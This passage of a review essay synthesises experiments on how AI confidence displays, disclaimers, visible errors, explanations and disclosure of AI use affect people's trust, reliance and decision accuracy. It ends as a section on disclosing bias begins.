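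The gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's shrank by 0.42 standard deviations while they worked with the AI. In the final round, without the AI, it was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. The effect did not differ significantly between people who were advised by the AI, shared the decision with it or watched it decide. Among the half of participants who learned after each prediction whether they had been right, the gap in the final round was no longer significantly smaller than at the start.

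The AI's confidence matched its own accuracy but was too high for the participants who adopted it, who were right about 64% of the time on their own. In the middle round, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving toward its 80% took them further from their real accuracy. Before they encountered the AI, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but afterwards the correlation was close to zero.

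Misjudging their own accuracy seems to have made people worse at using advice. Among those who could accept or reject the AI's prediction, people whose confidence was a poor match for their accuracy rejected correct advice more often and made less accurate final decisions, although these correlations were modest. The experiment lacked a group that worked with the AI without seeing its confidence, so practice or the AI's presence may account for some of the change in people's confidence. The researchers point out that people who began more confident than the AI tended to become less confident, which a general boost in confidence would not explain.

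People's confidence in a joint decision follows the AI's even more closely. Among participants who received the AI's advice, average confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 points for first answers and 3.0 points for final answers. A more recent experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a smaller effect of the same kind. Participants given no explanation rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.88 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.68 when it was low. Explaining the source of the uncertainty did not change participants' overall confidence or how much they said they relied on the AI.

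### Does admitting doubt earn trust?

Some evidence suggests that expressing uncertainty can increase trust. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Radensky and others in which a conversational system recommended music and showed its confidence through words and colours. The researchers varied the accuracy of these signals and found that accurate ones increased trust the most, without encouraging overreliance. Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with help from a simulated language model that expressed high, medium or low uncertainty. Medium uncertainty gave the best results for trust, satisfaction and performance, whether or not the advice was accurate.

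Two larger experiments found the opposite. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI search on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Some participants saw coloured highlighting of the passages in which the AI had high or low confidence. The highlighting reduced their trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Li and Aral report that this happened whether the confidence was high or low, but the "high" version highlighted confident passages in green and uncertain ones in orange, so the result doesn't show how people would react to green alone. Reference links increased trust, even when they were broken or invented, and by just as much.

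In the other experiment, reported in *Dual Effects of Uncertainty Expression in Human-Computer Interaction* (2025), 547 people in China talked with a language model about a controversial scientific topic. When the model expressed high uncertainty, people trusted the information and its source less and saw greater risks, but they also had longer conversations with it. The authors interpret this as a stronger desire for information. A developer who measured only conversation length would have considered the high-uncertainty version a success and missed the lower trust.

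Stakes might explain why the results differ, since a bad song recommendation wastes a few minutes and a wrong medical answer can do harm. But these experiments differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show whether stakes are the cause. The accuracy of the signal is a better-supported explanation, because Radensky and colleagues varied it within one experiment. Kim and colleagues' hedges were random, so participants had no reason to think they reflected the system's limits. Evidence on expertise is weaker still. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants who rated themselves as experts were no better at spotting errors, but they were crowd workers, and specialists might respond differently. Question difficulty seems to affect what people can do with a warning more than whether they trust its source.

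The effect of hedging also depends on what researchers count as trust. In experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Steyvers and colleagues, hedges lowered people's confidence in the particular answer, as they are meant to. Kim and colleagues' two trust measures gave conflicting results on whether hedges also damage the system's reputation.

A system's reputation also takes time to form, and these experiments were short. Kim and colleagues' participants took about 20 minutes, and Li and colleagues designed their three rounds to take 30. Records of everyday chatbot use cover longer periods, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they show what people write next and little about what they believe or decide. In an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin, described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, an AI's stated confidence affected whether people thought its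 answers were correct, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers. Someone who uses an assistant every day and keeps finding that its "not sure" answers are right may stop noticing the phrase.

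## Do general warnings and visible errors lower trust?

A hedge applies to one answer. Developers can also describe the whole system, for instance by stating how often it is right, or leave users to discover its errors. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) compared how stated and observed accuracy affect trust, in three experiments with almost 3,800 crowd workers. The models were much simpler than today's chatbots and gave only yes-or-no predictions.

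Participants read about two people who had met at a speed-dating event and predicted whether one of them wanted to see the other again. They then saw the model's prediction and could change their answer. In the first experiment, the researchers told most participants that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and repeated the figure beside every prediction. The rest got no figure. After 20 of the 40 cases, a screen showed each participant their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

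Before that screen appeared, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its prediction more often than the others. Those who had read 60% or 70% behaved much like those who had read no figure. Disclosing a mediocre accuracy therefore did not detectably reduce reliance compared with giving no figure, perhaps because people who saw none had already assumed the accuracy was mediocre.

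The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched before they saw the scores, and 1.4% afterwards. Its effect on self-reported trust shrank similarly. In the second experiment, when the model had been right in only 55% of the first 20 cases, people then relied on it about equally whether the researchers had stated 60% or 90%. In the third experiment, the researchers stated 50% or 90%, and the stated figure still affected reliance after people had seen the same poor performance. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no difference in the first experiment, but physicians face much higher stakes.

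### Expectations before first use

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, studied an email assistant that highlighted meeting requests and offered to add them to the user's calendar. Early tests showed that people expected such a tool to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50% so that it would disappoint them. They then tried preparing people in three ways, with a gauge showing the 50% figure, a set of example sentences with the assistant's verdict on each, and a slider that let people choose between more highlights and fewer.

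In a first study with 116 people, those who saw the gauge estimated the assistant's accuracy at about 68%, compared with 79% for those who did not. The gauge lowered expectations, but people who had just read that the assistant was right half the time still expected it to do considerably better.

An accuracy figure also leaves out what kind of errors a system makes. In the second study, 325 people each handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. Both versions were wrong on ten emails, so the same "50% accurate" notice would be true of either. One version missed eight meeting requests and highlighted two sentences that weren't requests, while the other missed two and wrongly highlighted eight. People judged the first to be right about 58% of the time and the second 71%, and they were more willing to use the second. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that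 users can easily ignore a wrong highlight, but have to find a missed request and schedule the meeting by hand.

### Permanent disclaimers

Many chatbots display a permanent line such as "AI can make mistakes". This is vaguer than either of these notices, since it gives no error rate and is true of every AI system. None of these experiments tested such a line, but the results of Yin and colleagues give some reason to expect it to have little effect. Stating an accuracy of 60% is a much stronger warning, yet it did not make people rely on the model less than reading nothing did.

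Their stated figure appeared beside every prediction, like a disclaimer, and its influence also shrank. But that doesn't show that people stopped noticing it, because they had just received better information, the model's score on 20 cases. Chatbot users rarely see such a score, so a disclaimer could keep any influence it has for longer, or people could stop reading it within a day. To find out, an experiment would have to follow users for weeks, compare those who see the disclaimer with those who don't, and measure whether they remember it and how often they check answers.

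Even if people kept reading it, a line that is the same under every answer couldn't show them which ones to check.

### Seeing an algorithm err

People can lose trust sharply when they discover a system's errors for themselves. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives the example of a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Most drivers would dismiss the mistake if it were their own, but many would lose confidence in a GPS that had made it.

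They ran five experiments with about 2,400 people in total. In the first, participants played an admissions officer and forecast how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. Before the main task, one group saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, a second made 15 forecasts and saw how they turned out, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentile points of the truth.

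The model was more accurate than people in all five experiments. But people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice* describes a University of Wisconsin experiment in which 160 students scheduled hospital rooms with advice from a computer or a human specialist. The students were less forgiving of the computer when the advice turned bad.

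*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to contradict this. The researchers asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then showed them an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the true figure. They told some participants that the estimate came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took an average. People moved 45% of the way toward the estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. The researchers found the same preference in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. When they asked other researchers to predict the attraction result, most expected people to prefer the human advice.

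The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also favoured the algorithm if they had not yet seen it perform. Both papers therefore suggest that people start out fairly favourable towards algorithms, and *Algorithm Aversion* describes what happens after they see errors. In the weight experiment, people received one almost perfect estimate and had seen no mistakes from its source.

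People's preference for an algorithm also depends on the alternative. People generally give too little weight to anyone's advice, so a person who prefers their own forecast to an algorithm's may be overrating themselves rather than distrusting the algorithm. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. But overrating oneself can't be the whole explanation, since Dietvorst and colleagues saw the same loss of confidence when the alternative was an anonymous stranger's forecast. Their participants also had to accept or reject the model for all ten forecasts at once, while Logg and colleagues' participants could move partway toward the advice.

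National security professionals who make forecasts regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

Seeing a system perform can also increase trust, because people see its successes as well as its errors. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people who saw how each prediction turned out generally trusted the AI more over time. But when they had trusted it on a case where it did worse than they would have done alone, their trust dropped on the next case and their own errors increased. The format of the task may help explain why Dietvorst and colleagues found mainly a loss of trust. A forecast of a student's percentile rank is nearly always off by some amount, so 15 forecasts look like 15 errors of different sizes, whereas a yes-or-no model with 80% accuracy is right four times out of five.

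An error can affect people's trust only if they notice it. They often miss errors made by a fluent chatbot, as happened with Jones and colleagues' assistant, which was always wrong.

### Confident errors

Errors lower trust more when the system has just claimed to be sure. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues tested this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Participants saw a question, an AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether they were correct. The researchers simulated the AI and made up questions whose answers nobody could know or look up. The confidence figure was the only useful clue, so the size of a bet reflects trust in that figure more than in the answers.

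One group saw 60 questions on which the system's confidence was a good guide to whether its answer was right. Another group saw ten questions like this, then five wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more normal questions. The second group bet less on average (5 cents, compared with 7 cents) and became worse at judging which answers were right (78% correct, compared with 89%).

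The researchers then varied the number of confident errors. Earnings in the table are in cents and run from the 19th question.

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 92% | 207 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 88% | 188 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 82% | 193 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 90% | 158 |
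| 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 86% | 147 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 84% | 118 |

A single confident error lowered bets by about half a cent, which could be due to chance. After five such errors, bets had still not recovered by the last 20 questions, even though people by then judged the answers almost as well as those who had seen no confident errors. They had learned to use the confidence figures again but were still reluctant to bet on them, and they earned about a quarter less.

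Participants had good reason to lose trust at first, because if the system's 85% figures were accurate, five errors in a row at that level would happen only about once in 13,000 runs. Keeping their bets low through dozens of accurate figures cost them more. The game took under seven minutes on average, and nobody told participants that the fault had passed, so the experiment doesn't show how long distrust lasts when people use a system over weeks, or whether an explanation would shorten it.

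Underconfidence reduced people's earnings nearly as much as overconfidence did. When the AI gave five correct answers with only 10% to 40% confidence, people's bets fell less than after confident errors. But they went on to earn 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 cents for people who had seen confident errors and 5.2 cents for those who had seen neither. The usual measure of calibration error counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally, which fits their effects on earnings better than their effects on trust.

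Distrust also spread from one subject to another. In a version with both trivia and mathematics questions, the researchers placed the confident errors in only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. People distinguished between the subjects, as the older automation studies would suggest, but a system that makes confident errors in mathematics may also lose trust on questions it handles well.

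### Explaining a disappointing result

Some developers explain a system only when someone has reason to be unhappy with it. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec tested this on 103 people in an online course who had graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, lenient and careless graders. Each learner received only the grade, the grade and a description of the adjustment, or both of those plus the original grades and how the algorithm had changed them. The learners then rated the system's fairness and accuracy, their understanding of it and their trust in their peers, and Kizilcec combined these ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6.

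| | Grade only | Adjustment explained | Original grades also shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade about as expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |
| Grade lower than expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |

When learners got no explanation, the disappointed ones trusted the system much less than the satisfied ones did. Describing the adjustment closed this gap, but adding the original grades reopened it. The extra figures may have confused learners or drawn their attention back to the outcome. Each score in the table comes from only a small number of learners, so the exact values are uncertain.

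The description presented the algorithm as a way to correct other people's bias, which is more flattering than admitting that the algorithm itself may be wrong. The result is therefore better evidence about how explaining a procedure affects trust than about how admitting a limitation does.

### Admitting that AI was involved

A professor who tells students that AI helped grade their essays is disclosing how the grading was done, not warning that the grades may be wrong. The trust at stake is the students' trust in the professor. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this kind of disclosure, with more than 5,000 people.

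*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an article from the researchers' university, reports that trust fell in every experiment when people disclosed AI use. Students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading dropped by 16%. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output.

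*I Use AI at Work*, the two researchers' summary for the Mexican business school EGADE, adds that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but frequent use of AI made no difference.

Trust fell even further when someone else revealed the AI use, for instance after running the work through a detector. Keeping quiet therefore preserves trust only if nobody finds out. If exposure lowered trust twice as much as disclosure did, a person would lose less trust on average by disclosing whenever the chance of exposure was above one half.

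These losses don't measure how much trust an AI system would lose by admitting its errors. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann argue that people see work done with AI as less normal, and the person behind it as less committed and less authentic. All three objections would apply even if the AI never made a mistake. The loss is smaller among people who think AI is accurate, however, which suggests that doubts about quality play some part.

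### A warned failure and an unannounced one

The email assistant study comes closest to directly comparing the trust lost through a warning with the trust lost through an unannounced failure. Kocielnik and colleagues measured acceptance on a seven-point scale before the notices appeared and again after people had handled the 20 emails. Acceptance combined people's ratings of whether they would use the assistant, recommend it, and find it helpful, productive and not annoying.

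In the version that missed most of the requests, acceptance fell by 0.81 points among people who had no preparation and by 0.29 points among those who had seen the accuracy gauge. The 0.29-point fall includes any drop caused by the gauge itself, so the warning and the failures together lowered acceptance less than the failures alone. With the slider, acceptance fell by 0.17 points.

The evidence is weak, because the first two figures come from 23 and 16 people and the difference between them is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The slider's advantage is significant by that standard. In the version with stray highlights, none of the three preparations made a detectable difference. According to the researchers, this version seemed about as accurate as people had expected, so there was little disappointment for a warning to reduce.

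Everyone in that experiment met the failures. In ordinary use a warning reaches all users, including those who would never have seen anything go wrong, so it can cost more trust than it saves. Suppose the gauge alone lowers acceptance by c points, and a share p of users meet failures like these. The average loss is 0.81p without the gauge and c + (0.29 − c)p with it. The gauge is better for acceptance when

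p > c/(0.52 + c).

Kocielnik and colleagues did not measure acceptance after the gauge and before the task, so c is unknown. If the gauge accounted for all 0.29 points, it would be worthwhile when more than 36% of users met such failures. If it accounted for 0.1 points, the threshold would be 16%.

A system that gets one in 100 answers wrong has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 uses, so regular users will probably encounter one. But one error is much milder than ten errors in 20 emails, and a single confident error had no clear effect on Dhuliawala and colleagues' participants. Users of a very accurate system may therefore lose little trust because of its errors, so a general warning may have little loss to prevent.

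Exaggerating a model's accuracy is riskier than making no claim about it. Yin and colleagues found that people who saw that the model had outscored them tended to rely on it more afterwards, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy.

Kocielnik and colleagues' preparations protected people's opinion of the assistant, but people who received them handled the emails no more accurately or quickly than people who did not.

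## Does showing limitations lead to better decisions?

A warning can protect people's opinion of a system without improving their decisions, as happened with the email assistant. To test whether openness improves decisions, researchers measure how often people's final answers are right after they have seen the AI's. A warning can make those final answers more accurate only if people who doubt the AI can get a better answer another way.

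### Confidence scores and shared errors

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age, occupation and marital status. Participants made their own prediction first, then chose between it and an AI's. They gained five cents if their final choice was right and lost two if it was wrong. Some also saw how often the AI was right about similar people, as a number out of ten.

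When people couldn't see the AI's confidence score, they switched to the AI about equally often whatever its confidence. When they could see the score, they switched much more often if it was over 80%, and apparently less often if it was under 60%. The pattern was the same among people who had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's prediction. This selective trust did not make the final answers more accurate. However, each version of the experiment had only nine participants, so the researchers could have missed a small gain.

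Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 75% of the time and was more accurate than they were at every level of confidence. When the AI was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so relying on it more changed few answers. When it was unsure, the case was usually hard for people too.

On a yes-or-no question, if a person and an AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. Cases that both get right count equally towards both scores, so in any group of cases

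AI's accuracy − person's accuracy = share only the AI gets right − share only the person gets right.

Suppose that on its low-confidence cases the AI is right 58% of the time and the person 54%. The AI's low confidence is justified, but a person who goes back to their own answer at every disagreement will be right 54% of the time instead of 58%. A warning that sends people back to their own judgement when the AI is unsure helps only if they are more accurate than the AI on those cases, or can tell which of their own answers are good.

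Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by hiding marital status, the most useful fact, from the AI and telling the participants that it was hidden. This made no significant difference. On a separate test, the AI scored 83% without marital status and 84% with it, so knowing it probably gave the participants little advantage.

### Doing better than either alone

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, use the term "complementary performance" for when a person and an AI are more accurate together than either is alone. They reviewed studies in which an AI's explanations improved people's decisions, and in each one the AI alone would have done better still. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%.

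Their own experiments used questions that people and the AI answered about equally well. Crowd workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%, while people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. On the other two tasks, people with the AI's help also did better than either people or the AI alone. But everyone who had the AI's help saw its confidence, so the experiments can't show how much of the gain came from the confidence figures.

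*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) provides better evidence on that point. It compared AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more participants using the AI outperformed both the AI alone and themselves alone. On the pairwise measure that Steyvers and colleagues used, where guessing scores 50%, every ten-point improvement in separation added about two points of joint accuracy.

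In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people who saw an explanation of the AI's confidence were less likely to follow its wrong advice than people who saw the advice alone, as long as that confidence was suitably low. When the AI was overconfident in its wrong advice, they were more likely to follow it.

### Explanations and noticing mistakes

Bansal and colleagues tested whether seeing an AI's reasons helps people notice when those reasons are bad, as many designers hope. They highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict on each review and added short written arguments to the logic questions. People were no more accurate with these explanations than with confidence figures alone. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the answer was right and lowered it when the answer was wrong.

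The researchers also tested a design that comes close to admitting doubt. When the AI's confidence was low, it presented the case for its second-choice answer as well as its first. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but they were no more accurate overall, even when a person had written the explanations. People who doubted the AI's answer still had to work out the right one.

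Showing how a model works can make its mistakes harder to correct. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some saw the formula, which added $350,000 for every bathroom, and others saw only the price it produced. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the formula valued it far too highly. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't.

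The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd floor plan. In the last experiment, they told some participants in a note that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the two groups nearly disappeared. A short warning about one case offset the problem more than full disclosure of the model's workings did. Estimating the prices before seeing the model also seemed to help, though this evidence comes from comparing separate experiments.

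### Making people think first

Several designs try to make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient three times out of four. In two ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately, and one also stated the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. In the three "cognitive forcing" designs, people had to answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

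| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the suggestions (1–5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but people who never saw the AI still did much better on the meals it got wrong. Adding the confidence message to the explanation made no significant difference. Forcing also barely changed overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points on the meals the AI got right, which offset most of the 19-point gain on the meals it got wrong.

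People found the forcing designs more complex. The average differences between designs in trust and in willingness to use the system were small enough to be due to chance, but people who reported more of either tended to do worse on the meals the AI got wrong. A company that chose its design by user satisfaction could therefore end up with the one whose users are least likely to notice the system's errors.

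The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2% to 11% accuracy on the harder task of choosing both the right ingredient and its best replacement. Other people went from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

### Sources and contradictions

Doubting an answer is more useful when people can look things up. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with 308 people, who answered eight yes-or-no factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers chose questions that most people got wrong unaided, and half of Theta's answers were wrong. Answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

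| People's correct answers | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When Theta was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Average of the two | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow the system's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. The best format depends on how accurate the system is. When half the answers were wrong, people did slightly better with sources alone than with sources and an explanation. If they behaved the same way with a system that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 77% with sources and an explanation, and 71% with sources alone.

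Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people were right 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% if they didn't. People chose whether to click, so some of that difference may be due to who clicked rather than to the links. The links were also real and mostly accurate. Li and Aral found that broken or invented links raise trust just as much as valid ones, which suggests that showing sources would do harm in a system that makes them up.

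Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations had more than two thirds of South Americans living in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions were accidental warnings that people could check without knowing the subject. A system that writes more polished explanations would remove this clue without necessarily making fewer errors.

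### Experts who know something the AI doesn't

Radiologists often have information that the AI lacks, which is rarely true of crowd workers. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probability for each condition and the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used, changing each independently. They judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test.

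The AI, an image classifier from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's probability and a radiologist's own would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so they could have gained from working together. Seeing the clinical history brought the radiologists' assessments 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, they moved their estimates towards them, but their assessments did not improve on average.

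The average combined two opposite effects. Radiologists did better with the AI's help when it was confident that a condition was absent. When it gave an intermediate probability, they did worse than they did without it. An AI that reports its uncertainty can therefore make experts less accurate, even when they have information that it lacks.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's probability too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own judgement, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose that 20% of patients have a condition, which is odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that multiplies the odds by four, to 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI also reports 50%, based only on the same shadow, so she should stay at 50%. If she mistakenly treats its report as fresh evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and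 reaches 4 to 1, or 80%.

In the researchers' model, a radiologist whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight still adjusts her judgment in the right direction, though not far enough, so the AI's help never makes her decisions worse. Her decisions can get worse if she counts the same evidence twice. The researchers conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's answer.

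### Results across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and that reported enough detail to compare them. To put different tasks on one scale, they divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation of the scores.

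People working with an AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two partners working alone. In tasks where people chose among fixed options, the shortfall was 0.27. In tasks where they created something, such as text or an image, the combination did 0.19 better than the better partner alone, though this could be chance because there were only 34 results.

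The results depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the two together beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, they fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same set-up for several tasks. People classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with help from an AI that was 73% accurate. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with help from an equally accurate AI, which was less than the AI achieved alone. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

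Neither displaying the AI's confidence nor providing explanations made a significant difference. This finding comes from comparing experiments that also differed in many other ways, so it is weaker evidence than Zhang and colleagues' direct test, but the two results are consistent.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. *AutoAnalysis* reports that people with generative AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Gains over people working alone were larger when the AI gave explanations. That doesn't mean the explanations helped people spot errors, since anything that makes people accept more advice will raise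 their accuracy if the AI is more accurate than they are. Results were also better when people and the AI handled different parts of the task. In both analyses, results varied so much that the averages are a poor guide to how any particular product will perform.

### When the AI is better than the person

Even GPT-4, a model from 2023, outperformed physicians on some written cases. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a trial in which physicians had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial found a modest benefit from GPT-4, and that other recent work suggests larger benefits when physicians are trained in AI or work with it more collaboratively.

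People often reject too much of a strong AI's advice. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants scored 37.0% alone and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answers, although they had been told, correctly, that the AI was right about 76% of the time. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a review that found underreliance more common than overreliance. Prompting people who already underrely on an AI to doubt it more would lead them to reject even more of its good advice.

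Prompting doubt only where the AI is unsure also helps little if people are weak there too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment on 122 questions where an AI had low confidence. Some participants saw the AI's two most likely answers. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they found the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

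Doubting an AI's answers helps less when the AI is much more accurate than the person using it. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI is right in 95 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a person is right in 75. The person is right in three of the five cases the AI gets wrong, and wrong in 23 of the 95 it gets right. If a general warning leads the person to overrule the AI in half of their disagreements, they correct one or two errors and add 11 or 12, which lowers the score from 95 to about 85. Now suppose the AI instead flags ten cases, including all five of its errors, and the person would be wrong in two of the other five. If the person relies on their own judgement in those ten cases alone, they correct three errors and add two, which raises the score by only one point, to 96.

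Forcing people to think has a similar limit. In the meal experiment, it improved performance by 19 points when the AI was wrong and reduced it by roughly 5 when the AI was right. If w is the share of cases the AI gets wrong, forcing people to think helps overall when 19w > 5(1 − w), which means the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. That threshold is approximate because the 5-point loss comes from rounded averages, but many current systems are wrong much less often than that on the tasks people give them.

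A person working with a more accurate AI can still improve on its results. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) evaluated an AI that helps people review requests for court judgments against defendants who have not responded. The AI was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every legal requirement, but reviewers who used it generally did better than either the AI or the unassisted reviewers. They sometimes followed its wrong recommendations, but they gained more from the right ones. This task may suit human review with AI help because reviewers can check each requirement against the documents instead of relying on a hunch.

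Checking takes time, however. Participants who opened Theta's sources spent about a minute longer on each question than those who didn't. If an AI is wrong once in 20 answers, a user who checked every answer at that rate would spend 20 extra minutes for each error found. If the AI could flag a fifth of its answers, and those included nearly all its errors, checking only the flagged answers would take a little over four minutes per error.

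Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions, a person may be worth including beside a more accurate AI if they prevent rare but very harmful errors. An employer would have to test whether the person prevents such errors, because people who have seen an AI's wrong answer can be worse at finding the right one than people who haven't. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, even people who had to stop and think identified the right ingredient about half as often as people with no AI.

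## How should a system tell people that it may be biased?

Bias is harder to disclose than doubt about a single answer because it is a pattern across many answers, each of which can look reasonable on its own. A biased system makes more errors, or more errors of a particular kind, for one group of people than for another.

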